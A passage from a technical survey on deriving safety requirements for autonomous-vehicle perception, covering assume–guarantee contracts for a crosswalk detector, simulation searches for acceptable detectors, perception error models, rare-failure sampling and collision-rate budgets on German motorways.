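The exact formula is awkward for a supplier to use. Its unions and complements soon become unreadable, and it includes variables that are neither inputs nor outputs of the missing component. For example, a detector team cannot test a requirement on the probability of stopping correctly, because a detector does not output that probability.

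Pacti therefore restricts the form of a contract. Each contract declares its inputs and outputs. Its assumptions may refer only to inputs, and its guarantees only to inputs and outputs. The assumptions and the guarantees are each a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Since any refinement of the quotient also solves the problem, Pacti looks for one of this form.

Pacti computes the quotient mostly by eliminating variables. Suppose that a guarantee φ mentions a variable y outside the missing component's interface, and that Γ is what the other contracts establish about y. Pacti must find a condition ψ that doesn't mention y and that, together with Γ, implies φ. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2023) prove in *Context-Aided Variable Elimination for Requirement Engineering* that the weakest such condition is ∀y (Γ → φ), which requires φ to hold for every value of y that Γ permits.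 For an assumption φ, Pacti instead computes the strongest consequence of Γ ∧ φ that doesn't mention y, which is ∃y (Γ ∧ φ). When all the formulas are linear inequalities, elimination amounts to minimizing or maximizing an expression under linear constraints.

The Pacti paper illustrates this with two buffers in series. The whole system has input i and output o', and must guarantee o' ≤ 2i + 1 assuming i ≤ 1. The existing buffer turns i into an intermediate signal o, and guarantees o ≤ 2i assuming i ≤ 2. The missing buffer turns o into o', so its contract must not mention i.

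1. For the assumption, i ≤ 1 and o ≤ 2i together imply o ≤ 2.
2. For the guarantee, the missing buffer has to keep o' at or below 2i + 1 without knowing i. Since o ≤ 2i, the limit 2i + 1 is never lower than o + 1, so it is enough to require o' ≤ o + 1.
3. The existing buffer's own assumption, i ≤ 2, already follows from i ≤ 1, so it adds nothing.

The result is a buffer that assumes o ≤ 2 and guarantees o' ≤ o + 1.

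Incer and colleagues prove that Pacti's answer always refines the exact quotient, so every component that satisfies it will work, but it may exclude others that would also have worked. In the buffer example it excludes none. Calculations with contracts tend to be pessimistic because each contract allows for its own worst case, and these worst cases may never occur together. When Incer and colleagues composed the contracts of a small digital filter, they obtained a maximum error of 0.769, while trying every combination of inputs gave 0.688.

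### The crosswalk detector contract

The crosswalk case uses seven variables. The distance to the crosswalk is d. The detection rates for a pedestrian, another object and an empty crosswalk are TP_ped, TP_obj and TP_emp. The satisfaction probabilities in these three cases are P_ped, P_obj and P_emp. A detector takes d and yields the three rates, and a controller takes the rates and yields the three probabilities. A "behaviour" here is only a list of values for these seven variables, so the controller's contract has to capture everything about steering, braking and repeated scans.

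| On the crosswalk | Vehicle must guarantee, for 1 ≤ d ≤ 10 | Controller assumes | Controller guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | P_ped ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d) | TP_ped ≥ 0.6 | P_ped ≥ 1.58·TP_ped − 0.622 |
| Other object | P_obj ≥ 0.8(1 − 0.1d) | TP_obj ≥ 0.3 | P_obj ≥ 0.068·TP_obj + 0.93 |
| Nothing | P_emp ≥ 0.95(1 − 0.1d) | TP_emp ≥ 0.6 | P_emp ≥ 0.2·TP_emp + 0.799 |

Incer and colleagues chose the vehicle's guarantees as an illustration and obtained the controller's guarantees by sampling. For a given detection rate, they varied how the detector's errors were distributed over the wrong labels and used a Markov chain to compute the satisfaction probability for each distribution. They then used a linear program to fit a straight line below the computed values. The controller's assumptions give the range of detection rates they sampled.

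Each of the three labels has a sub-controller with its own contract. The 2023 paper merges these contracts, an operation for several requirements on the same component, while the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* composes them. Both operations give the same result here because no sub-controller uses another's output, so Pacti lists all the assumptions and all the guarantees.

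For the pedestrian, Pacti has to eliminate P_ped. The controller's contract establishes only that P_ped is on or above the line 1.58·TP_ped − 0.622. The vehicle's guarantee has to hold for every value that this allows, including the lowest, so the line itself must reach the target:

1.58·TP_ped − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 − 0.099d

TP_ped ≥ (1.612 − 0.099d) / 1.58 ≈ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The quotient's guarantee also contains the controller's assumption, TP_ped ≥ 0.6. The sloping bound falls to 0.6 at d ≈ 6.7, and for larger d the 0.6 minimum is the stricter requirement.

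| Distance d | Required P_ped | Rate from the sloping bound | Required TP_ped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 6 | 0.396 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.582 | 0.6 (floor) |
| 10 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.6 (floor) |

For the other two classes the controller's lines are so high that the vehicle's targets never come into play. The strictest target for other objects is 0.72, at d = 1, and at the lowest permitted rate of 0.3 the controller already guarantees 0.95. For an empty crosswalk the strictest target is 0.855, and the controller guarantees 0.919 at a rate of 0.6. Only the floors remain. The 2023 paper also prints a sloping bound for the empty crosswalk, TP_emp ≥ 0.75 − 0.474d, but this never exceeds 0.28 and is therefore redundant. The thesis leaves it out and gives the detector contract as:

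1 ≤ d ≤ 10 (assumption); TP_ped ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, TP_ped ≥ 0.6, TP_obj ≥ 0.3 and TP_emp ≥ 0.6 (guarantees).

A detector team can test this requirement without knowing anything about the controller. It has to measure the detection rates at each distance and compare them with the minimum rates.

### Testing the fitted inputs

If the controller satisfies its contract and the detector satisfies the derived one, the algebra guarantees that the vehicle satisfies its own. The algebra only assumes that the controller satisfies its contract, and Pacti has no function for checking a component against a contract, so it wouldn't detect a wrong line. Some of the lines can be checked by hand, because the 2021 crosswalk model, which Incer and colleagues adopted, has simple dynamics and rules. The checks below measure distance in cells and assume, as the model does, that errors are independent.

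Even if the pedestrian line is correct, no detector can be shown to meet a target above 0.958, the value the line gives at a perfect detection rate (1.58 − 0.622). A car that only just met that target would fail at about one pedestrian in 24. With a target of 0.99, the formula gives TP_ped ≥ 1.02, which is impossible. Neither contract limits rates to at most 1, so nothing would cause Pacti to report an error. The published example avoids an impossible rate only because the factor (1 − 0.1d) lowers the target to 0.891 at the shortest distance.

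This ceiling comes from using a straight line as the bound. The controller obeys the rules whenever the labels are correct, so with a perfect detector the true satisfaction probability is 1, provided that the car starts with enough room to stop. Take a car at speed 2 that is four cells from the crosswalk. It has to slow down in each of its next two steps. If the detector reports "nothing" whenever it misses the pedestrian, both labels must be "pedestrian", and the probability of stopping correctly is TP_ped². A straight line that stays below this curve can touch it at only one point. The tangent at TP_ped = 0.79 is 1.58·TP_ped − 0.624, which is almost exactly the published line. The line fits well in the middle of the range but is 0.044 too low at a perfect rate, where accuracy matters most for a safety requirement.

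Adding a second line, P_ped ≥ 2·TP_ped − 1, would help. It is also true for this car, and it touches the curve at a rate of 1. With it, a target of 0.99 would require a detection rate of 99.5%, which is demanding but possible. The car meets its target if either line reaches it. The new line gives the looser requirement up to about d = 1.9, and the published one does beyond that. Pacti's lists cannot express "either" because all their inequalities must hold, so Pacti would have to return something stricter, such as the requirement from one line at every distance. That answer would still be sound, but it would exclude some adequate detectors.

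More seriously, a line fitted to samples may be wrong for cases outside them. Neither contract includes the car's speed. A car at speed 3 that is seven cells from the crosswalk must slow down three times in a row. If the detection rate is 0.6 throughout and the detector reports "nothing" at every miss, the car stops correctly with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The controller's contract guarantees a probability of at least 0.326, so it is false for this car.

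The derived detector contract is still strict enough for this car. It requires a detection rate of 0.77 at four cells and 0.895 at two, so the probability is at least 0.6 × 0.77 × 0.895 ≈ 0.41, which exceeds the target of 0.297 at seven cells. But this does not follow from the quotient, because the controller's contract uses a single detection rate for the whole approach.

A detector can satisfy the lines for the other two classes and still cause the vehicle to violate its contract. Suppose a detector recognizes 30% of other objects and reports the other 70% as pedestrians. On an empty crosswalk, it reports "nothing" 60% of the time and a pedestrian 40% of the time. If it also finds every pedestrian, it satisfies the whole detector contract. Suppose also that a car at speed 1 is two cells before a trash can on the crosswalk. If the next label is "pedestrian", the car stops in the last cell,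 which φ₁ forbids. The car therefore obeys the rules with probability 0.3, but its contract requires 0.64. On an empty crosswalk, the probability is 0.6 and the requirement is 0.76.

For these two classes, a better contract would limit false reports of a pedestrian instead of using the detection rate, because only those reports make the car stop. With the car two cells away, the limits would be 36% when there is another object and 24% when there is nothing. These limits are also linear inequalities, so Pacti could handle them. Incer and colleagues state that the satisfaction probability for each class depends mainly on that class's detection rate. This can hold only for detectors that rarely mistake other things for pedestrians, which was presumably true of the sampled ones.

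The floors of 0.6 for the pedestrian rate and 0.3 for the object rate are where the sampling began, and the controller doesn't suddenly fail below them. A detector below a floor is outside the sampled range, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is safe. For two of the three classes, the derived requirement consists only of such a floor.

The vehicle's own requirement is the weakest input. It falls steadily with distance and reaches zero at d = 10, where even a car that never stops for pedestrians would satisfy it. The thesis explains that the required probability may degrade when the car is far from the crosswalk. A lower requirement at longer distances would make sense for a single scan, since the car can correct an early mistake later, but the satisfaction probability already covers the rest of the approach, including any corrections, and a car that starts further away has more room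 to stop. With a constant target of 0.9, the same calculation would require a detection rate of 96% at every distance, instead of the looser rates in the table. If one unit of d is a metre, like a cell in the crosswalk scene, the contract also covers only the last ten of the roughly 27 metres that a car at 60 km/h needs to stop.

Incer and colleagues acknowledge part of this by presenting the numbers as an illustration and noting that the lines hold only over the range of rates they sampled. In a thesis, Badithela expects better detectors to raise the satisfaction probabilities, and supports this with a sensitivity analysis using 20 random confusion matrices for each pedestrian detection rate. The satisfaction probability came close to 1 when the rate exceeded 99%. The published line certifies only 0.942 at 99%, so a closer fit at high detection rates would probably improve the derived requirement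 more than any change to the algebra.

### Contracts with time and with probabilities

The 2023 version of Pacti handles only linear inequalities, so the crosswalk rules, which are written in temporal logic, enter the contracts as fitted probabilities. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends the tool to GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic whose formulas combine conditions on the start, rules that must always hold, and goals that the system must reach again and again. As before, the method gives up some exactness to keep the answer sound and readable.

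One example is an emergency-braking system in which the missing part is the supervisor that issues speed commands. One second after a command, the vehicle's speed is within 0.5 m/s of the commanded value. To leave a margin of one metre, the system must keep that speed, in metres per second, at or below d − 1, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. Allowing for the tracking error, the supervisor can meet this limit by commanding at most d − 1.5, or 3.5 m/s at a distance of five metres. To ensure progress, the car must also repeatedly reach 1.5 m/s if the road is repeatedly clear, and a command of 2 m/s is enough for this.

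An engineer could use temporal contracts like these to state the crosswalk rules directly instead of summarizing them in one line. But GR(1) has no probabilities, so it cannot express a detection rate, and the braking example assumes the measured distance is correct. Hampus and Nyberg point out in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* that most research on contracts has left probabilities out, even though machine learning and ghost objects from sensors introduce them in practice. Their theory builds probabilities into the contracts, whereas the crosswalk example treats each probability as one more number in a list.

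## Finding the acceptable detectors by simulation

Calculating a contract quotient requires a contract for the controller. Engineers may be unable to write one that is both true and useful for a full planner, which predicts traffic, compares many paths and has its own emergency rules. They can still run the planner in a simulator, choosing the detector's error characteristics and recording whether the simulated car breaks its safety specification. This method treats the planner, the vehicle and the street as a black box, using only the recorded results.

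Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, put the problem in a compact form. Let η be a list of detector characteristics, such as the detection rate and the field of view. Each simulated run, or episode, either meets the specification or fails, and P_fail(η) is the probability that it fails. The acceptable detectors form the safe set

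I = {η : P_fail(η) < γ},

where γ is the failure threshold. In the 65-cell crosswalk model, η could be the pair (a, b), the probabilities of reporting a pedestrian correctly and as another obstacle. The safe set would then contain every pair for which (a + b)⁹ × a exceeds 1 − γ. A real planner has no such formula, so an engineer has to estimate P_fail from many episodes at each point.

### The search loop

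The simplest search divides the possible characteristics into a grid and runs thousands of episodes at every point. Katz and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright, using a camera and a perception system to estimate its angle and angular velocity. The two characteristics were the standard deviations of the errors in these estimates. An episode failed if the pendulum tilted by 45 degrees or more, and γ was 0.1. A grid of 21 × 21 points with 10,000 episodes each took 4.41 million episodes. Katz and colleagues used the result as the true answer when they tested faster methods, which all follow the same loop:

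1. Simulate one candidate η.
2. Update a probability distribution over P_fail for the candidates.
3. Choose the next candidate, favouring points where more episodes are likely to enlarge the known safe set.
4. When the budget runs out, admit each η for which the probability that P_fail(η) < γ is greater than δ.

Katz and colleagues set the confidence δ to 0.95. They compared three ways of carrying out the loop.

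A Gaussian process fits a smooth surface through the measured failure rates, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the measurements. The method accepts a point if the surface plus about 1.64 standard deviations is at most γ. Each measurement provides information about nearby points, but it requires a fixed batch of episodes, so the method runs as many episodes on a clearly unacceptable detector as on a borderline one.

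A threshold bandit treats each point as a slot machine with an unknown chance of success and looks for all the machines whose chance exceeds a threshold. It runs one episode at a time, so it can concentrate on the points that need more evidence. If every value of P_fail is equally plausible at the start, the probability that P_fail is below γ after n episodes without a failure is 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ⁺¹. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, a point therefore needs at least 28 episodes. The method ignores results from neighbouring points.

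Smoothing bandits, which Katz and colleagues introduced, also run single episodes but share the results between neighbouring points. A result at one point also counts at another, with weight exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length that sets how far results are shared. At a distance of ℓ the weight is 0.61, so ten safe episodes at one point count as about six at the other. Far from all the data, the counts approach zero and the method treats P_fail as unknown.

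| Method | Episodes per step | Uses neighbours' results | Result on the pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | A fixed batch | Yes | Most of the safe set after 5,000 episodes, with no unsafe points |
| Threshold bandit | One | No | Most of the safe set after 5,000 episodes, with one unsafe point |
| Smoothing bandit | One | Yes | Most of the safe set after 500 episodes; two unsafe points after 2,000 |

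If results were not shared between points, each point would need 28 episodes to be admitted, so 500 episodes would be enough for at most 17 of the 441 points. The smoothing bandit's speed therefore comes mainly from the assumption that similar detectors are similarly safe. Where the failure probability rises steeply, this assumption can lead the method to admit an unsafe point because its neighbours are safe. To reduce this risk, Katz and colleagues estimate ℓ separately at each point. If the neighbours' results predict a point's own results badly, the estimate of ℓ falls and the method gives the neighbours less weight at that point.

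At a 95% confidence level, the safe set can still include some unsafe detectors, most likely near its edge. A developer looking for the cheapest acceptable detector will probably choose one near that edge, so the choice needs to be tested in new simulations before it becomes a requirement.

### Detecting other aircraft

In the second test, an aircraft used a camera to detect another aircraft and then chose a manoeuvre to avoid it. The detection rate fell in a straight line with distance r, in metres:

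P_detect(r) = y₀(1 − r/x₀) for 200 < r < 1,000, and 0 otherwise.

With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, for example, the system detects an aircraft at 500 metres with probability 0.75. The third characteristic was the horizontal field of view, which ranged from 30 to 100 degrees. The reference grid had 3,528 points and required about 35 million simulated encounters. A detector was acceptable if fewer than 30% of its encounters ended in a near mid-air collision.

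Katz and colleagues gave their simplified detectors detection rates at or below those measured for two real neural networks. This is cautious as long as detecting more never makes the aircraft less safe, and in 200 simulated encounters the simplified detectors did lead to more near collisions than the networks.

On both problems, smoothing bandits with learned lengths needed the fewest episodes, and more than 95% of the points they accepted were safe. The Gaussian process missed many borderline points with 100 episodes per measurement, and using 5,000 let it find them but made it much slower.

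The tests used a pendulum and an aircraft, so they don't show what detection rate a car needs. The algorithm would work with a driving simulator, and a detection rate that falls with distance would suit the approach to a crosswalk. But the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 are far too lenient for a car. If γ is 10⁻⁶, accepting a single point takes about three million episodes without a failure, and accepting a grid of 441 points would take 1.3 billion if no results were shared between points.

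### Searches with road vehicles

Singh and colleagues search over sequences of world-model errors rather than over error rates. They call the boundary around a scenario's safe sequences the "safe contour". If nothing else in the scenario is random, P_fail(η) is the probability that a detector with characteristics η produces a sequence outside the contour. The same contour could therefore be used for many detectors.

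The search is difficult because it has so many dimensions. Even with only one error value per time step, a ten-second scenario with ten steps per second has 100. Singh and colleagues suggest first finding the largest safe error at each step while keeping all other errors at zero. This narrows the search but cannot replace it, because missing a pedestrian in every frame is unsafe even if missing them in any single frame is harmless. They also suggest leaving out physically impossible errors and objects that could not hit the car. A simplified simulator that passes the object list straight to the planner could cut a ten-second run to a few milliseconds.

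Another suggestion is to follow a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest object, until the car becomes unsafe. This works best if larger errors are always more dangerous, but this is not guaranteed. In the hand-worked crosswalk chain, missing the pedestrian in the first cell made the car more likely to stop correctly. A contour drawn around safe samples may therefore enclose unsafe sequences.

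The final requirement is that perception must report objects with the right class and a sufficiently accurate box within one distance ahead of the car, another at its sides and a third behind it. Separate limits apply to the error in the car's own position. At 60 km/h, the distance ahead would have to be at least the 27 metres the car needs to stop for a pedestrian. Singh and colleagues did not run the method, so they give no such numbers.

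In *Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Philipp, Qian and colleagues applied a similar search to a prototype planner that had driven on public roads in Hamburg. They varied the errors in tracking and locating an oncoming vehicle and derived quantitative limits for one scenario. They consider the method useful for a first set of requirements. The later thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* covered more scenarios and checked an object detector against the derived requirements, completing the process from planner to component test.

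*CODEI* (2025), a more recent method, derives perception requirements from the planner's queries about possible collisions, which it records as simulated vehicles drive through many scenarios. For each query, it samples positions in which another object would collide with the vehicle, then traces plausible paths back to where that object would be at the time of the query. Perception must be able to detect objects at those starting positions. For a car approaching a crosswalk, they would include places on the pavement from which a pedestrian could reach the car's path in time to be hit. Each new simulation can only add requirements, so stopping early may leave some out.

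### Simulating a detector's mistakes

All these searches need simulated errors that resemble those of a real detector. One option is to render camera images and run the detector on them, but this is slow and the images differ from real ones. A perception error model avoids rendering. It takes the true objects from the simulator and returns the list a real perception system might have produced, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) was an early proposal of this kind.

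Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such a model to real data in *PEM*. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on 1,000 scenes from nuScenes and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and ten-metre rings, and used four levels of visibility to account for objects that hide one another. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility level, a two-state Markov chain determines whether an object changes from detected to missed or back, and a normal distribution generates errors in its distance and angle.

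The chain matters because it can produce long runs of misses. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames. If its misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, that probability is about 4%, even though the average detection rate is the same. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reports a related effect in simulated traffic-signal control, where persistent gaps behind trucks and buses misled the controller more than random misses at a similar average rate. A safe set that describes misses only by their average rate can therefore include a dangerous detector.

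Piazzoni and colleagues tested three versions of their model with a jaywalking pedestrian, running each 500 times. With only a front camera, the car came within one metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, or with all the sensors combined, it never came that close. The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it reported the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner did not expect a collision. Piazzoni and colleagues counted an object as detected if its reported position was within ten metres of the true one, so position errors smaller than that did not lower the detection rate. For this planner, η would have to include position error as well as the detection rate. The 500 lidar runs without a near miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of one is below about 0.6%.

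More realistic models are also harder to search. The Apollo model has seven parameters for each combination of sector, ring and visibility. Out to 100 metres, there are 480 combinations and so 3,360 parameters, whereas Katz and colleagues searched over two or three. Even a grid of six characteristics with 21 values each would have 86 million points. A practical compromise is to keep the fitted pattern of errors and vary only a few numbers, such as a factor that multiplies every miss probability. The resulting requirement holds only for detectors whose errors roughly follow that pattern.

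An error model is valid if it makes the car behave as it would with the real perception system. Developers can check this directly when both the model and the real system run in a simulator. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that models of lidar detectors reduced the computation needed in CARLA without making measures of the car's behaviour less accurate. Piazzoni and colleagues note that properly checking a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests.

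Rendered images have a similar problem, because a network may give the right answer on a synthetic image for a reason that would not hold on the road. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street scenes with synthetic copies from ten image generators. They tested one network that chooses a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. Agreement between a network's outputs on the real and synthetic versions was at best weakly related to whether it relied on the same parts of the image in both. None of the three networks detects objects, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be for a pedestrian detector.

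### Failures too rare to appear

In plain simulation, the relative error of an estimated failure probability μ after N runs is about 1/√(Nμ). For μ = 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 1% requires 10¹⁰ runs. Faster computers help, but some of the fastest simulations leave out the detector. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) runs emergency-braking simulations on graphics processors but leaves sensing delay, noise and missed detections to future work.

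Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its detector misses in six consecutive frames, each with an independent probability of 0.1. The collision probability is then 10⁻⁶. If the simulator raises the miss probability to 0.5, one run in 64 ends in a collision. Each collision counts as (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a collision, so the estimate still averages 10⁻⁶. Estimating the probability to within about 10% now takes about 6,300 runs instead of 100 million.

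In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combined this technique with a perception error model. They trained the model to reproduce how a YOLO detector's performance on real traffic images from the KITTI data set varies with an obstacle's type, position and visibility. In CARLA, a car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it, and had to brake when the car in front stopped. A gap of less than two metres counted as a crash.

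Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Setting the detection rate to 50% throughout produced crashes in 77 of 100 runs, but gave a useless crash probability estimate of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Most of those runs included many misses while the cars were still far apart, and these misses made the runs extremely unlikely without contributing to the crash. The adaptive method learned to keep the detection rate close to normal at long distances and lower it as the cars came closer. After ten rounds of 100 runs, 52 of a final 100 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

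No one can check that figure by plain simulation, and its standard error is about three quarters of its size. The error model is a larger source of doubt, because it assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the obstacle's recorded features. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather and time of day also affect detection and that the model leaves out false alarms. If the detector never recognized one in every million vehicles, perhaps because of their unusual shape, the crash probability would be at least about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times their estimate. At such low probabilities, rare conditions missing from the model can change the result far more than sampling error can.

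Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a related method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Ten million plain simulations gave a collision probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate, 50,000 plain simulations would produce only about three collisions on average. With that budget, the plain simulation estimates were off by 28% on average, compared with 9% for the new method. However, the random disturbances included the pedestrian's movements as well as errors in the perceived position and speed. In the sampled collisions, the pedestrian stepped into the road and slowed down in front of the car, so the probability doesn't isolate the detector's contribution. To derive a detector requirement, an engineer would have to hold the pedestrian model fixed and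 vary only the perception errors.

Both methods estimate the failure probability for one error distribution, but finding a safe set requires an estimate for each candidate detector. Innes and Ramamoorthy used about 1,200 runs, including 100 to prepare the sampler. Repeating this at 441 grid points would take about 530,000 runs, or an hour and a half at ten milliseconds per run. A fast simulator of the kind Singh and colleagues describe would make the computing time manageable, but the estimate at every point would depend on the same error model.

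In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations can never cover every driving scenario, so they use mathematics instead. They also model misses as a Markov chain and add random measurement noise. For a simplified linear vehicle, they derive a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired state, such as the right gap to the car in front, stays bounded. This bound only loosely limits the probability of a collision. If a collision requires the gap to be wrong by ten metres, the typical deviation must be at most about one centimetre for the average squared deviation alone to guarantee a collision probability of at most 10⁻⁶ at any one moment.

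## From a target collision rate to a permitted rate of missed objects

A simulation search finds the acceptable detectors for one scenario, whereas regulators usually state acceptable risk per hour of all driving. In the budget method, engineers start from that hourly figure, the target collision rate, and calculate how many perception errors per hour it allows, given that many errors happen when nothing is close enough to hit. They replace the full planner with a simple rule for when the car must brake, so they can do the arithmetic by hand.

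### Error rate times exposure

A missed object causes a collision only if the car is in a situation where the miss matters. Exposure is the share of driving time spent in such situations. If errors occur at a rate of λₚ per hour and the exposure is p, the collision rate is

λ = λₚ × p.

For example, if a detector fails once in 1,000 hours and the exposure is 1%, the car has one collision in 100,000 hours. An engineer finds the permitted failure rate by dividing the target collision rate by the exposure.

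*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) sums this product over misses and false alarms, speed ranges and road types, weighting each combination by its share of driving time. (MTBF is the mean time between failures, or 1/λ.) It also includes errors in distance and speed. If the detector reports a real car as further away or faster than it is, the planner underestimates the danger, so these errors count as misses.

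For objects that a car meets one at a time, such as pedestrians at crosswalks, it is easier to count encounters, where an encounter is one complete approach to one object. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do this for a car that brakes automatically for stationary objects on a straight road. The car's collisions per kilometre equal the objects per kilometre times the probability that perception fails to trigger the brakes in time. If the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km and perception fails in fewer than one approach in 1,000, there are fewer than 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. To avoid assuming that errors in different frames are independent, they use the miss probability in the most reliable frame as an upper bound for the whole approach.

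The two factors can come from different data, such as road statistics for the objects and recordings for the detector. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the product of the bounds holds with at least 90% confidence. A developer who replaces the detector only has to remeasure the second factor. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) reports that ISO 21448 adopted this method in an annex.

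*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the same reasoning to pedestrians. The permitted probability of hitting a pedestrian in an encounter is the mean time between encounters divided by the required mean time between accidents. If a car meets a pedestrian on a crosswalk every half hour and is allowed to hit one every million hours, the permitted probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million encounters.

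Only some dangerous manoeuvres end in harm, so ISO 21448 suggests accounting for three probabilities: that the situation can lead to harm, that nobody manages to prevent it, and that the result is severe. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the standard's example is needless emergency braking, which false alarms can cause. If another vehicle is following closely in 10% of cases, half of those following drivers cannot avoid a collision, and a fifth of the collisions cause serious injury, then one needless braking event in 100 leads to serious injury. A target of 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour therefore permits 10⁻⁴ needless braking events per hour.

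*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies mistakes in the standard's formula. The formula makes each probability depend only on the step before it, although severity, for instance, may also depend on what the car did earlier. It also covers only one dangerous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury. The corrected version adds up the contributions of every known chain of events, which gives an upper limit on the risk if the list of chains is complete.

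### When an error is safety-relevant

Oboril and colleagues count an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car either fails to make an emergency manoeuvre it needs or makes one it does not need. For a miss, this gives a condition that a program can check in every frame:

perceived distance > required safe distance > true distance.

If the detector does not report the object at all, the perceived distance is infinite.

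Suppose a car approaching a crosswalk needs 30 metres to stop safely, and a pedestrian is 28 metres away. If the detector reports 29 metres, the car still brakes, so the error is harmless. If it reports 35 metres or misses the pedestrian, the car drives on, so the error is safety-relevant. Missing the same pedestrian at 60 metres would not yet be safety-relevant.

The required distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving. This distance allows for the vehicle ahead braking as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes at an assumed minimum rate. A miss is severe if it is safety-relevant and can cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries. For collisions between two cars, Oboril and colleagues assume that such injuries require a speed difference of more than 30 km/h.

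### The German motorway case

Oboril and colleagues apply the formula to cars following one another on German motorways. These roads had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident about every 1.3 × 10⁵ hours. They suggest that an automated car should do 10 to 100 times better, with at least 10⁶ hours between failures.

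They took the exposure from HighD, a dataset of about 150 hours of motorway driving filmed by drones. They treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the car would reach it within five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Exposure at this speed | Contribution to total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
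| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All speeds | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

The total exposure is 0.199. The paper's text gives 0.176, the figure for the middle speed range, but its final limits use 0.199. For a target of 10⁶ hours between severe collisions, the permitted rate of severe misses is 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. A target that matches human drivers would permit about one every 26,000 hours.

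Exposure therefore relaxes the requirement only by a factor of five, partly because the definition of danger is broad. When a car is five seconds from reaching the vehicle ahead, a single missed frame will usually not cause a collision, so the limit is stricter than necessary for very brief misses.

Oboril and colleagues left out false alarms because brief ones rarely cause severe collisions in this traffic. At 130 km/h, a false alarm would cause a severe collision only if it triggered hard braking for a full second while another vehicle followed less than 20 metres behind. They also gave the whole budget to perception, assuming that an RSS safety check prevents planning errors from causing collisions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) instead provisionally assigns each hazard a share of the acceptable risk. If half of the motorway budget went to other hazards, the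 permitted miss rate would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

### A research detector against the budget

Oboril and colleagues also calculated a collision rate from a measured error rate. No public collection of motorway sensor data was large enough, so they tested PointPillars, the lidar detector from the crosswalk example, on recordings published by the company Lyft. The recordings contain 25,200 frames, or 5,040 seconds at five frames per second. The recordings lack detailed speeds for other vehicles, so the researchers assumed the worst case, with the vehicle ahead standing still and the car driving at the speed limit.

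PointPillars made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Dividing 17 by 5,040 seconds gives 0.0034 missed frames per second, or 12.1 per hour. The paper gives this as 12.1 errors per second, which is 3,600 times too high. With the motorway exposure, 12.1 missed frames per hour corresponds to about 2.4 severe collisions per hour, or 0.4 hours between failures. The detector would have to make about 2.4 million times fewer errors to meet the target of 10⁶ hours.

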